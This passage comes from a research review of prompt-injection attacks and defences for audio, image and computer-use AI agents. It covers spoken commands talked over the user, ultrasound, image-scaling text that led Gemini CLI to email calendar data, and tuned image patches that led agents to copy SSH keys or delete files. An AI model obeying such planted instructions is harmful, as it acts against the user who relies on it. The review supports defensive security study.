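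The disruption built up inside the encoder. At HuBERT's input layer, the representations of clean and altered speech had a similarity of 0.88, where 1 means they point in the same direction. By the last layer, the similarity had fallen to 0.08. The attack also disrupted recognisers and audio-language models whose internals the team had not used, including commercial ones. Garbling speech therefore appears to transfer between model families more easily than planting a precise instruction, probably because there are far more ways to misunderstand a sentence than to produce the attacker's chosen response.

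As a defence, the team built a new tokenizer, the component that turns speech into codes. They trained it to give noisy speech the same representations that another model gives the clean version, then trained it further on 2,000 recordings altered by their own attack. They report that it preserves meaning better when speech is noisy or has been altered by the attack. It could be a more lasting defence than a filter, because the alterations would have less effect on later processing.

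Both defences target changes that make a model misunderstand speech. AudioHijack needs finer control over the model's response, so an encoder that ignores small changes might stop it too. But an attacker with access to that encoder could prepare new recordings against it, as attackers did against WaveGuard and the attention monitor.

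## AudioAgentSecurity (2026): a second voice speaking over the user

To use AudioHijack, an attacker has to alter a recording before the user gives it to a model. With a live voice agent, an attacker can instead speak while the user is giving a command. The microphone picks up everyone within range, so the agent receives both voices in one recording.

*Piggybacking on Perception* uses the AudioAgentSecurity benchmark to test 11 models against attacks in which a second voice speaks over the user. It also proposes a defence that separates the voices. Two earlier studies tested simpler attacks, one with ordinary speech and one with wordless noise played through the air.

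### An ordinary spoken instruction

Hou, He and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Audio Language Models to Audio Injection*, gave five models a typed question about a recording to which an attacker had added sound. The added sound came before or after the original audio and did not overlap with it.

AudioAgentSecurity tested four kinds of attack. A background noise could mislead the model about the scene, as when a flushing toilet made it place a conversation in a bathroom. A spoken question could compete with the user's typed one. A biased remark about men or women could influence the model's answer about the speaker. A false reference point could distort a score, for instance by presenting a sad voice as the standard for the happiest rating. The toilet example may not be a real failure, since a person who heard the flush might give the same answer.

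The competing question is the closest of these to a prompt injection. The table shows how often each model resisted it, with and without a protective system prompt (standing instructions from the developer).

| Model | Resisted without the prompt | Resisted with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 10% | 32% |
| Salmonn-7B | 48% | 75% |
| Qwen-omni-turbo | 92% | 98% |
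| Phi-4-Multimodal | 94% | 96% |

The prompt helped Salmonn considerably but barely helped GPT-4o-audio, the most vulnerable model. The attacks used synthetic speech, but using recordings of real people instead changed the results by no more than 2 percentage points.

GPT-4o-audio's 97 percent failure rate seems to conflict with *Render Before Reading*, where spoken injections rarely worked on GPT-Audio mini, but both the models and the tests differ. In one of Hou and colleagues' examples, the user asks about the limitations of a type of software and the added voice asks about its strengths. Answering the wrong harmless question is a much smaller mistake than taking an action at a stranger's request.

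Hou and colleagues also found that models better at following instructions tended to resist injection less. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the team reports the same pattern after fine-tuning the open models to strengthen particular abilities. Models with better safety training resisted injection more.

### Noise played through the air

An attacker can also use a sound that contains no words. In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) computed noises that made Qwen2-Audio produce a chosen phrase, such as its wake phrase or an order to delete calendar events. This white-box attack worked in every run when the team supplied the noise as a file.

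Unlike Chen and colleagues, Sadasivan and colleagues also tested their attack through the air, playing the noises on a laptop and recording them with an iPhone 15. Noise they had prepared to withstand playback worked in all ten runs, while noise they had prepared only for use as a file never worked in this test.

"Worked" means only that the model's output contained the chosen phrase. The model had no tools and no user request to answer, so its writing an order to send money had no effect. Sadasivan and colleagues acknowledge that their basic scenario leaves out the separate wake-word detectors and password checks of real products.

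The noise still produced the wake phrase every time when the model had a system prompt to ignore background noise. A different noise, played over a person's speech, disrupted the model's transcription far more than random noise of similar strength.

Simple audio processing was more effective than the prompt. Changing the sampling rate by a fifth stopped the re-recorded noise completely, although the attack still worked from the original file. Compressing and restoring the sound with EnCodec, a neural audio codec, stopped the re-recorded noise at every setting. Noise reduction stopped it only at full strength. These results suggest that after playback, an attack can tolerate little further distortion.

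An adaptive attacker could probably regain some of that margin. Sadasivan and colleagues point out that attackers can prepare noise to survive a particular distortion, as their playback test showed. WaveGuard's simpler distortions failed against adaptive attackers for a similar reason.

### Ten ways to talk over the user

AudioAgentSecurity combines a spoken attack with a spoken user request. Its attacker has black-box access, cannot control what the user says and does not need to time the attack exactly. The team wrote or adapted 200 pairs of user and attacker requests in eight scenarios, including smart homes, banking, navigation and software development. In one pair, the user asks the agent to turn up the air conditioning while the attacker asks it to switch off the burglar alarm.

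The benchmark contains 2,160 attack recordings made with ten methods, which fall into three families.

| Family | Number of methods | What people in the room would notice | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inaudible | 2 | Little or nothing, because the command travels at very high frequencies | 76% |
| Hard to understand | 5 | A whisper, or a sound that resembles noise | 34% |
| Misunderstood | 3 | A voice that speaks very fast, in a dialect or in a foreign language | 57% |

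The agents could call more than 50 tools, all simulated, so the attacks could not switch off a real alarm. A language model judged whether each agent had followed the attacker by comparing the agent's behaviour with its response to the same request without an attack. The researchers warn that the model's judgements may be biased.

The attack success rate averaged 49.4 percent across all methods and models. It was highest on Gemini 3 Pro, at 69.1 percent. These rates are for models that newer ones have since replaced.

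Success rates varied widely around the averages. Whispered commands succeeded in 5.8 percent of trials and foreign-language ones in 72.4 percent. Average success also ranged from about 20 to 61 percent depending on which of six opening phrases the attacker used, so a model that resists one phrasing may fail against another.

Even when an attack did not hijack the agent, it could stop the agent from completing the user's request. Without an attack, the models completed 76 percent of requests on average, but with a second voice they completed 25 percent. When the attack was whispered, agents carried out neither the user's request nor the attacker's in at least 71 percent of trials.

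Agents sometimes followed both the attacker and the user, although AudioAgentSecurity defines a successful attack as one that makes the agent follow the attacker *instead of* the user. With high-frequency commands, Gemini 3 Pro followed the attacker in 86.5 percent of trials and completed the user's request in 51 percent, so it did both in at least 37.5 percent. These cases are probably the most dangerous, because a user who gets the expected result has little reason to look for a second action.

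### Are better models easier to hijack?

AudioAgentSecurity describes a "capability paradox", in which stronger models are more vulnerable to injected speech but remain more useful during an attack. Five of the 11 models show the pattern and its limits.

| Model | Requests completed without an attack | Attack success | Requests completed during attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.0% | 69.1% | 41.0% |
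| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 93.5% | 45.1% | 34.6% |
| GPT-4o-audio | 83.0% | 49.6% | 29.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65.5% | 50.5% | 23.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.0% | 27.0% | 10.1% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest attack success rate, but it also failed most ordinary requests. A model that often cannot carry out a clear command from its user will often fail to carry out an attacker's too. Dividing attack success by performance on ordinary requests roughly adjusts for this. The result is 0.64 for Flash-Lite and 0.74 for Gemini 3 Pro, so most of Flash-Lite's apparent advantage disappears.

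Across all 11 models, normal performance and attack success have a correlation of about 0.79. One weak model, Flash-Lite, accounts for a good part of this, but the tendency remains without it, with a correlation of about 0.63.

Qwen3-Omni-Flash is the best evidence that a capable model does not have to be this vulnerable. It completed slightly more normal requests than Gemini 3 Pro, yet the success rate of attacks against it was 24 percentage points lower. The experiment cannot isolate the cause, because the two models differ in their encoders, their training and much else.

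Resistance to one kind of spoken injection also does not predict resistance to another. Qwen-omni-turbo resisted 92 percent of the competing questions in Hou and colleagues' test, but overlapping commands hijacked it in 56.4 percent of trials, possibly because the user in Hou and colleagues' test typed the question. A model that gives typed text priority over sound would do well in that test, but this priority would not help when the user and the attacker both speak.

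### Ultrasound in a digital file

The method based on DolphinAttack had the highest average success rate, 81.6 percent. This is surprising because DolphinAttack needs a live microphone, while the main benchmark supplies its recordings as digital files.

Many audio models could not receive ultrasound from a file. Sadasivan and colleagues supplied sound to Qwen2-Audio at 16,000 samples a second, which cannot represent frequencies above 8 kHz. Gemini also downsamples audio files. A command made only of ultrasound should have disappeared before it reached the model.

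The successful files therefore probably contained the command at ordinary speech frequencies by the time the models processed them. The team may have simulated the microphone's effect, or a change of sampling rate may have shifted the high frequencies down. The results of the proposed defence support this explanation, because the defence blocks a recording only after transcribing a second voice, and it stopped more than half of the ultrasonic attacks that had previously worked.

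If so, the benchmark tests whether a model obeys a command after a microphone has converted it to speech and mixed it with the user's voice. This is useful because a real ultrasonic attack would produce such a recording. But the 81.6 percent figure doesn't account for the difficulty of getting the ultrasound into the microphone, which limited DolphinAttack to a few centimetres on some phones. It may also overstate how well these attacks work compared with whispers or noise-like sounds, because the converted command could be the clearest speech in the benchmark.

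### Trials with loudspeakers and a real phone

The physical trials include the missing steps. From half a metre away, attacks succeeded 69 percent of the time on average when the source was directly in front of the device, and 28 percent when it was at a right angle.

Ultrasonic and near-ultrasonic attacks weakened most with distance, while audible speech that the user misunderstands weakened less. AudioAgentSecurity tested a foreign-language command on three additional models at 2, 3, 4 and 5 metres, and it succeeded in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and distance. The paper cautions that these are individual cases, not reliable success rates.

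In another experiment, 20 volunteers used a Doubao AI Smartphone, a commercial phone with an assistant that can operate apps. They asked it to check the weather and plan a route while the team injected other commands. Each volunteer completed ten trials with each family of attack, for a total of 600 trials. The volunteers did not know when an attack would come or what form it would take.

Inaudible attacks made the phone carry out the attacker's command in about 60 percent of trials, and the volunteers rarely noticed them. Noise-like attacks also worked often, but volunteers noticed the odd sounds. When commands were in a dialect or foreign language, volunteers might hear the voice without understanding it. In a separate demonstration, the assistant texted a link to the user's live location to the attacker's phone.

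This is better evidence about ultrasound than the benchmark provides, because the signal passed through the air and the microphone of a commercial product. It is still limited evidence about the public, because the volunteers all came from the researchers' own laboratory, were between 20 and 40 years old and made the same request every time. An owner who knows nothing about such attacks might be less alert than the volunteers, while someone next to the phone who speaks the foreign language would understand the command at once.

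The team reported its findings to the developers of Doubao and Qwen before publication, but does not claim that either company has fixed the problem.

### Separating the voices

The proposed defence is called CADV, short for Cascaded Audio Decoupling and Verification. It is mainly a channel-level defence, since it checks the mixed recording before the agent receives it, although its last step uses a transcript. It works in three steps:

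1. A speech-separation model divides the recording into a dominant track, which CADV assumes is the user, and a weaker one. If the weaker track is almost silent, CADV lets the recording through.
2. A speaker-recognition model converts each track into a vector that represents the voice. CADV measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. If the similarity is below a threshold, it treats the tracks as coming from different people. The threshold varies with the relative strength of the weaker track, because faint voices are harder to compare.
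3. A speech recogniser transcribes the weaker track. CADV ignores very short transcripts and those that contain only sounds such as laughter or interjections.

CADV blocks the recording only if the weaker track is loud enough, belongs to a different speaker and contains meaningful words. If a user asks for the weather while someone else tells the phone to forward verification codes, CADV should detect two voices, classify them as different speakers and transcribe a full sentence from the weaker one.

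Unlike ordinary speaker verification, CADV compares the two voices with each other, not with a stored sample of the owner's voice. A visitor can therefore use the device without registering, and the company does not need to keep a voice print. However, CADV can detect that two people spoke but cannot identify which of them is the owner.

The defence reduced the success of every method. These are the results for six of the ten:

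| Method | Success without CADV | Success with CADV |
|---|---|---|
| High frequency | 70.6% | 2.3% |
| Noise-like texture | 49.0% | 6.2% |
| Dialect | 56.2% | 18.8% |
| Short pulses | 75.5% | 25.1% |
| Foreign language | 72.4% | 29.0% |
| Ultrasonic | 81.6% | 34.0% |

With CADV in place, the average success rate across all ten methods fell from 49.4 to 13.9 percent, but an attacker could still choose the method that CADV handles worst. The paper singles out ultrasonic attacks as ones CADV detects especially well, yet they had the highest success rate of the ten against the defence.

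AudioAgentSecurity also compared CADV with two kinds of prompt warning on Qwen3-Omni-Flash. The warnings reduced attack success somewhat, but CADV reduced it further. A text warning can tell the model to obey only the user, but it cannot separate the sounds, so the model still has to work out which words the user spoke. The comparison covers only one model, which is limited evidence, but it is consistent with the uneven results of Hou and colleagues' system prompts and the failure of Sadasivan and colleagues' warning.

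### Harmless voices

CADV's main weakness is that it can block harmless requests when other people are talking nearby, and those people are usually not attackers. AudioAgentSecurity tested this by adding recorded background sounds to 200 harmless requests for each of six places and counting how many CADV wrongly blocked.

| Background | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|
| Station | 0% |
| Street traffic | 0.5% |
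| Bus | 1% |
| Park | 1.5% |
| Cafeteria | 14% |
| Office meeting | 35% |

At the false positive rate for meetings, a user who gave an assistant 20 commands would lose about seven of them. The third step does little to prevent these errors because it does not check whether the second voice is giving the agent an order. A colleague's remark about the budget is a meaningful sentence from a different speaker, so it passes the same test as a malicious command.

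AudioAgentSecurity suggests that the agent could ask the user to confirm a doubtful request. This is better than silently rejecting the request, but frequent questions would be tiresome in the places where CADV makes the most errors, and an attacker could also try to talk over the user's spoken answer.

An adaptive attacker could also get around the voice comparison. AudioAgentSecurity acknowledges that CADV becomes less reliable if the attacker replays the user's own speech or uses a good clone of it, because both tracks then appear to come from the same person. Its tests did not include such attacks. CADV also depends on finding two voices in one recording, so it may have nothing to compare if a stranger gives a command while the user is silent.

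Like liveness detection, CADV suits the command channel better than the content channel. A recorded meeting normally contains several speakers, and a user who asks for a summary wants the agent to process all of them. If CADV checked the recording, it could block it for having more than one speaker.

### Who may give the order

Newer agents still have trouble with second voices, even when nobody is attacking. *VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 voice systems, including Gemini 3.8 Live and OpenAI's GPT-Live, on simulated calls to an electricity company. The systems completed 38.7 percent of calls with no background sound and 41.4 percent with street noise, but only 8.6 percent with a television playing. Some agents answered the broadcast as though the caller had spoken, and others cancelled their own replies.

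The agents had difficulty with competing speech; the street-noise result shows that loud surroundings alone were not the problem. Some failures may be due to how Meyer and colleagues connected the systems, since they left noise reduction off in at least two. The study did not test whether a television could make an agent carry out a specific command.

Developers can train a model to focus on one speaker. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) describes training a model to understand the main speaker without revealing what bystanders say. The trained model scored 91.7 percent on a combined measure of both abilities, compared with 75.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The training covered only conversations with one main speaker and may fail when there is more than one. It was designed to protect bystanders' privacy, so the score does not show how well the model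 would resist a bystander trying to control it.

A model has to detect the change of voice to ignore an intruder. *Still Between Us?* (2026) tests this with 2,000 interruptions whose words could plausibly continue the user's sentence, so the model has to rely on the sound. A transcript without speaker labels would look like one person talking, and a text-based guard reading it could not detect that someone else had added the last part.

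Recognising a different voice is not enough to determine whether the agent should obey it. In a family or an office, several people may be allowed to give some orders but not others. Wang and colleagues see the same limitation in selective hearing and in detectors that judge whether speech is addressed to a device.

*MSI-Bench* (Xiong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with scripted conversations between two or three people. In some of them, one person asks the agent to do something that only another person may approve, such as changing that person's booking. The agent should act if the other person has agreed, refuse if they have objected, and ask if they have not decided. In English, GPT Realtime 2.1 at its highest reasoning setting got 86.5 percent of these cases completely right, and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 76 percent.

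The team then replaced the audio with an accurate transcript that named each speaker, which removed the need to tell voices apart. Some smaller open models improved greatly. Gemma 4-12B gained more than 40 percentage points and reached about the level of the commercial models. The two Gemini models gained at most about 10 points and still failed 10 to 22 percent of the cases that involved a speaker's authority or information the agent had to keep from someone.

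Separating voices better would therefore solve only part of the problem for the strongest models. Some errors also persisted in the open models. Xiong and colleagues found that when the person with authority had said nothing either way, these models went ahead in 28.6 percent of cases with audio and 33.3 percent with the transcript.

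## Image scaling (2025): text that appears when a picture is shrunk

A picture can hide a written instruction that becomes readable only after the service shrinks the image for the model. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025), by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, describes such attacks on several commercial products, most of them Google's.

### How shrinking can change a picture

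To reduce a picture to a quarter of its width and height, a program turns each block of 4×4 pixels into a single pixel. The quickest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one pixel from each block and ignores the other fifteen. If the copied pixel is black and the other fifteen are white, the block looks nearly white in the large picture but becomes black in the small one. When this happens in many blocks, the small picture can show something that a viewer of the large one would not make out.

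Area scaling averages all sixteen pixels, so the same block becomes a very light grey, 239 on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). To make it black, an attacker would have to blacken the whole block, which would also be visible in the large picture.

Engineers call this flaw **aliasing**. When samples are too far apart to capture a rapidly changing pattern, they may produce a different pattern. Averaging helps prevent aliasing in pictures, much as a phone's low-pass filter does in sound, but the fastest resizing methods skip the averaging.

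### Ten years of small classifiers

*Seeing is Not Believing* introduced the attack in 2019, when most image classifiers accepted only one small size, such as 224×224 pixels, and software had to shrink nearly every photograph. The classifier received a different image from the one people saw at full size. The paper reports that the altered pictures caused obvious errors on cloud services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though the attackers did not know how these services resized images. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) applied the method to training data, where someone checking the full-size pictures would not see the images the model learned from.

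The attack does not depend on the model, because the picture has already changed by the time the model receives it. In *Adversarial Preprocessing*, Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020) traced the attack to the small number of original pixels that determine the resized picture. They also asked 36 people what they could see in altered pictures. Participants missed most of the hidden pictures when the resizing methods of two popular software libraries, OpenCV and TensorFlow, reduced the width and height more than fivefold. A third library, Pillow, uses more pixels as the reduction grows, and participants always spotted the hidden picture with two of its methods.

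### Calendar data sent to a stranger

Newer models accept pictures of many sizes, but the services around them often still shrink large ones. Trail of Bits used this shrinking to plant instructions in a picture instead of a false object. Its main demonstration attacked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, which was connected to a user's apps through the automation service Zapier. The user uploaded a picture that looked harmless. Shrinking it produced readable instructions, and the agent followed them by emailing data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker.

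The user had no chance to intervene. Gemini CLI did not show a preview of the reduced picture, which was a weakness of Gemini CLI itself. The agent could also use Zapier's tools without asking, because Zapier's default setup had switched on a "trust" setting. According to Google's manual, *MCP servers with Gemini CLI*, this setting skips every confirmation for the connected server and is off by default in Gemini CLI.

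Trail of Bits also reports successful attacks on Gemini's web interface, the Gemini API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, Vertex AI Studio (Google's workspace for developers) and Genspark, an agent from another company. Vertex AI Studio displayed the picture at full size, so even a careful user would not see the shrunken version that the model received. Trail of Bits gives no success rates for any of these products. It describes data theft in detail only for Gemini CLI, but the summary of its later Black Hat Europe talk, *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), also mentions unauthorised tool use on Vertex AI, Google Assistant and Genspark.

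Neither Trail of Bits' account nor SecurityWeek's *AI Systems Vulnerable to Prompt Injection via Image Scaling Attack* includes a statement from the vendors. The permissions in the main demonstration later changed. By September 2026, Zapier's command for connecting Gemini CLI no longer turned on the trust setting, so under Google's default the agent would ask before using a tool. This may have been a side effect of a new login procedure rather than a response to the attack.

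Google announced that Gemini CLI would stop serving consumer accounts on 18 June 2026 and moved those users to a successor, Antigravity CLI, while business customers could stay, according to TechRadar's *Google is making Gemini CLI users switch to its new Antigravity 2.0*. It is unclear from either the new command or the new product whether Google fixed the resizing.

### Pictures that read differently at different sizes

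The 2025 attack relied on the arithmetic of particular resizing programs. In *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (November 2026), Zhao, Ji and colleagues tested pictures that depend much less on the program. The words are part of the picture's coarse pattern of light and dark. At full size, fine texture distracts from them. Shrinking the picture removes that texture and makes the words clear, much as stepping back from a mosaic makes its figure clear.

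The test set had 300 pictures, which combined 30 hidden instructions with 10 kinds of scene. The team reduced each picture from 512×512 to 64×64 pixels and asked four commercial models to describe both versions and report any text. An attack succeeded if a model reported the hidden instruction in the small version but not in the large one. Success rates were 54.33 percent for Gemini 3 Flash, 57.67 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 60.33 percent for GPT-4o and 62.67 percent for Qwen3.5-Plus. Attacks using pictures from an existing generator that can embed text-like patterns had an average success rate of 41.08 percent.

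These figures measure what the models could read, and a model that reports an instruction has not necessarily obeyed it. Zhao and colleagues do not claim that people would miss the words at full size. The effect faded quickly when the team shrank the same pictures less.

| Size after shrinking | Original pixels for each remaining pixel | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| 64×64 | 64 | 58.75% |
| 128×128 | 16 | 17.68% |
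| 224×224 | about 5 | 6.85% |
| 336×336 | about 2 | 5.60% |

Current services rarely shrink a 512×512 picture. It needs only 361 squares, which is within Anthropic's published limits, so even a standard Claude model would receive it at full size. Zhao and colleagues call the reduction to 64 pixels a stress test and do not assume that deployed models work at that size. The risk is more realistic in apps that produce tiny thumbnails. Trail of Bits expects scaling attacks to matter more on phones and other small devices, which more often force images into a fixed size.

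Zhao and colleagues also placed the pictures on web pages with both ordinary controls and controls that belonged to the attacker. They then had two agents use the pages.

| Agent | Noticed the instruction, baseline | Noticed it, new pictures | Harmful action, baseline | Harmful action, new pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.33% | 67.67% | 2.33% | 4.00% |
| GPT-4o | 12.67% | 30.33% | 1.67% | 3.67% |

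In 300 cases per agent, harmful actions rose from 7 to 12 for Gemini and from 5 to 11 for GPT-4o. Differences this small could be partly due to chance. Getting these agents to read the text was clearly not enough to control them. Trail of Bits did get an agent to send private data through a real service, but didn't report how many attempts it took.

### Better resizing

A developer can replace the resizing method without changing the model. Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling and designed two new attacks to defeat it. Both attacks always produced the intended small picture, but the hidden photograph was visible in every large version. The attack that changed fewer pixels still had to alter about half of them in most cases. Choosing an original that already resembled the hidden photograph did not help enough to conceal it.

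The team also built a filter for developers who want to keep a vulnerable method. It finds the pixels that the resizer will use and replaces each with the median of its neighbours. An attacker can shift that median only by changing many of the neighbouring pixels. After filtering, a classifier recognised the original subject in at least 99.6 percent of altered pictures, and the filter ran almost ten times faster than the classifier. *Decamouflage* (2020) argues that this kind of reconstruction degrades the image. Filtering reduced the classifier's accuracy on unaltered photographs by about 1 percent at most, but it could damage small print in a screenshot more than it damages a photograph.

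Trail of Bits considers it unwise to rely on finding the least vulnerable scaling method, because attacks are not limited to common methods. That seems right as a warning against treating the resizer as a complete defence, but it is a weak reason to keep one that discards fifteen of every sixteen pixels. The 2020 tests swapped one photograph for another, whereas a prompt injection needs only a few legible words in a picture the attacker chooses, so area scaling may leave a smaller safety margin against text.

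Averaging prevents a few pixels from deciding the result, but it doesn't stop the pictures from November 2026, because their words are present in the averages themselves. In a separate test on Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model, Zhao and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 68 percent without a defence and 67 percent with area scaling. Blurring, compression, a simple median filter and random masking were equally ineffective.

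### Comparing several sizes

A detector can instead look for the change in meaning. *Decamouflage* and *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) both describe detection methods. Detection can also find altered pictures in an existing collection and help identify who made them, whereas a repaired resizer only makes such pictures harmless.

ScaleGuard, a detector by Zhao and colleagues, reads the text in the full-size picture and in nine reduced copies, made at three sizes with three resizing methods. It rejects the picture if text that is missing at full size appears consistently in the copies. On 70 attack pictures, it lowered the success rate from 61.4 to 24.3 percent. The team then gave an attacker access to the detector and one round of retraining. On 40 new pictures, the success rate was 42.5 percent without ScaleGuard and 15 percent with it.

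These rates depend heavily on how strict the judge's standard for success is. When the text had to match exactly, the first test's success rate was only 15.7 percent without ScaleGuard and 5.7 percent with it. Most of the original "successes" must therefore have been partial readings.

ScaleGuard rejected none of the 70 harmless pictures in the first test, which is encouraging, but the sample is too small to rule out a troublesome false positive rate. A detector that wrongly flags 3 percent of harmless pictures would still flag none in a set of 70 about one time in eight. With a 3 percent false positive rate, a service that receives 2,000 harmless pictures a day would raise about 60 false alarms daily. ScaleGuard also has to process ten versions of every picture, and the team did not measure the delay.

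### Size limits and an honest preview

Trail of Bits would prefer that systems stop shrinking pictures and limit the size of uploads instead. This removes the step that the attack exploits, but it also rejects many ordinary phone photographs, which someone then has to shrink before uploading. Anthropic recommends resizing pictures before upload for a different reason, to keep the coordinates in a model's answers accurate, but doing so also means that the user's copy matches what the model receives. The user could still overlook text that appears in the smaller picture, and if software resizes the picture automatically before upload, the shrinking is still hidden from the user, but happens on their own device.

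A size limit protects against hidden resizing only if the service applies it before shrinking the picture. OpenAI applies its general limit of 30,000 patches after any resizing. In an example from OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator*, a 6000×6000 picture needs 35,344 patches at the "original" detail setting, so the service rejects it. At "high" detail, the service shrinks the same picture to 2,500 patches, or about one pixel for every 14 in the original, and accepts it. Whether an attacker could exploit this depends on the resizing method.

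If a service must shrink pictures, Trail of Bits recommends showing the user the image the model will receive, even in command-line tools and APIs. Such a preview works well against scaling attacks because text that a model can read in the smaller picture is usually legible to a person too. By contrast, AudioHijack's recordings contain no instruction that a listener could find.

The preview has to be the exact file sent to the model, because a browser could make a separate thumbnail of the same size with a different scaling method, and the words might not appear in it. Even an accurate preview fails if nobody looks at it. Users can't be expected to inspect every picture when an agent collects dozens from web pages. People who see a harmless preview after every upload will probably stop checking, much as Carlini and colleagues expected users to ignore a beep after every voice command.

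Trail of Bits recommends requiring confirmation for sensitive actions, however images are resized. This would have interrupted the calendar theft, and it also applies to instructions that are visible at every size. But users can easily lose this protection, because Gemini CLI lets them approve a single call, always allow a tool, or always allow everything on a server, according to Google's manual. Someone who once chose the last option for Zapier would be in the same position as Trail of Bits' test user, with Zapier's tools running without confirmation.

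### The same gap as ultrasound

DolphinAttack's commands became speech inside the microphone, where nobody could hear them. Similarly, a scaling attack's text appears during routine processing, after the user has last seen the picture. In both cases, the machine ends up with an instruction that a person could understand, and engineers can fix the step that created it.

Image-scaling attacks are much easier to fix than ultrasound attacks on phones, because a provider can change its resizing software for all its users at once, while a phone's microphone and amplifier stay in use for years. A service that shrinks a picture also normally has the original file and can compare the two, whereas some phones filter out ultrasound before any program can compare it with the recovered speech.

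A text-based guard is also more useful here than against spoken commands, provided it reads the reduced picture. Users seldom give an agent written instructions inside photographs, so a holiday picture containing an instruction to email a calendar is suspicious whoever sent it.

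## AgentHijack and related tests (2026): instructions on an agent's screen

In the image-scaling attacks, the user chose a picture and uploaded it. An agent that operates a computer takes its own screenshots, often many in a single task, and they include whatever is on the screen.

Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers, describes how this works. The user types a request, and the model requests a screenshot. The developer's software captures the whole display and returns it as an image. The model then chooses an action, such as a left click, and gives its position in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot. The software clicks there and returns a new screenshot showing the result. This continues until the model stops requesting actions. Willison, a software developer, pointed out in October 2024 that earlier models from Anthropic and OpenAI could not give positions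 in a screenshot.

A single model reply can also include several actions, such as a click, some typing and another screenshot. Anthropic therefore tells developers to check each action before it runs if they want a person to confirm the important ones.

A screenshot gives the model a shop's own buttons, an advertiser's banner, a pop-up and the user's open email as pixels in one picture, without marking who supplied each part. The browser stores which server an advertisement came from and where each button leads, but the screenshot usually shows neither.

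*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes computer-use agents, which work from screenshots alone, from browser-use agents, which also receive a numbered list of the page's buttons and fields.

Anthropic warns that instructions on web pages or in images may override the user's. Its classifiers scan screenshots for possible injections and, when they flag one, steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user.

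### Readable words and tuned patches

An attacker can put an instruction in a pop-up, forum post or document on the agent's screen, where a person could read it too. The attacker doesn't need to know the model's internals, and the same words may work on several models.

An attacker can instead use an image patch, a picture whose pixels have been adjusted until a particular model tends to produce a chosen output. The patch contains no written instruction, and a person may see only an ordinary illustration. It is the visual counterpart of an AudioHijack recording, and making one usually requires the same kind of access to a model's internals.

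### From model output to a changed computer

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested in *AgentHijack* whether an image patch on a web page could make an agent run harmful commands. In their example, the user asks the agent to prepare the installation of tmux, a tool for working in a terminal (the window where people type commands to the operating system). The agent opens a technical web page that has the attacker's patch among its pictures.

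The team combined 15 harmful goals, two web pages and four harmless user requests into 120 cases. They ran each case once on each of five small open models, for 600 runs in total. The goals included copying the user's private SSH key (a file that can give access to other computers), changing a configuration file, deleting course notes and stopping a VPN service. One page was a GitHub project page and the other imitated CSDN, a Chinese community for software developers. The researchers controlled both pages and ran the agents on isolated virtual machines.

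They measured success at three points:

1. **Output:** the model's text contains the attacker's complete command.
2. **Action:** the agent's software recognises the output as the intended action, which is to open a terminal and enter the command.
3. **Effect:** a check of the machine afterwards finds the change the attacker wanted.

| Model | Output | Action | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89.2% | 66.7% | 55.8% |
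| Aguvis-7B | 83.3% | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 70.8% | 43.3% | 14.2% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79.2% | 50.0% | 6.7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100.0% | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| All five | 84.5% (507 of 600) | 47.0% (282 of 600) | 20.3% (122 of 600) |

Each overall rate is a share of the same 600 cases. Attempts changed the machine as intended in 20.3 percent of all cases, which is about 43 percent of the recognised actions.

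The output rate overstates harm because a model's output has no effect until the agent's software acts on it. Some models wrapped the command in an explanation or left it incomplete, so the software could not use it. Other attacks produced a usable action, but the agent typed it into the wrong window, ran the steps in the wrong order or was blocked by a restriction on the machine. The gap was largest for UI-TARS, which was the most vulnerable of the five models by output rate, although none of the 120 attacks on it had the intended effect.

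Liu and colleagues also describe the output figure inconsistently. They list it with the results of the live tests, but elsewhere call it an offline measurement, made before the agent visits the page. If it is offline, the fall from 84.5 to 47.0 percent has two causes. The agent's software rejected some outputs, and the patch changed slightly when a browser displayed it and the agent captured it in a screenshot. The figures don't show how much each contributed.

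The effect rate differs widely between models. Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 successes, and the rate for the other four models together is 11.5 percent. Some of the effects also fall short of completed harm. Deleting a folder does real damage, but the SSH key test only checked whether a copy of the key existed in another folder on the same machine, so it doesn't show that anyone could steal the key.

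The test conditions favoured the attacker. The team prepared each patch on the same model it then attacked, and for a fixed position on a known page. In a separate test, the model produced the attacker's command in 11 of 12 trials with the patch in its original position, but in none of 96 trials with the patch moved to one of eight other positions. All four harmless requests also required the agent to use a terminal, so the harmful command departed less from the task than it would for an agent booking a hotel.

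Still, these were changes to working computers, and a user could easily miss them. In some successful attacks, the agent ran the harmful command and then continued with the user's task. Ordinary pictures in the same place did not trigger the attack, which is good evidence that the tuned pixels caused it.

### An advertiser's part of the page

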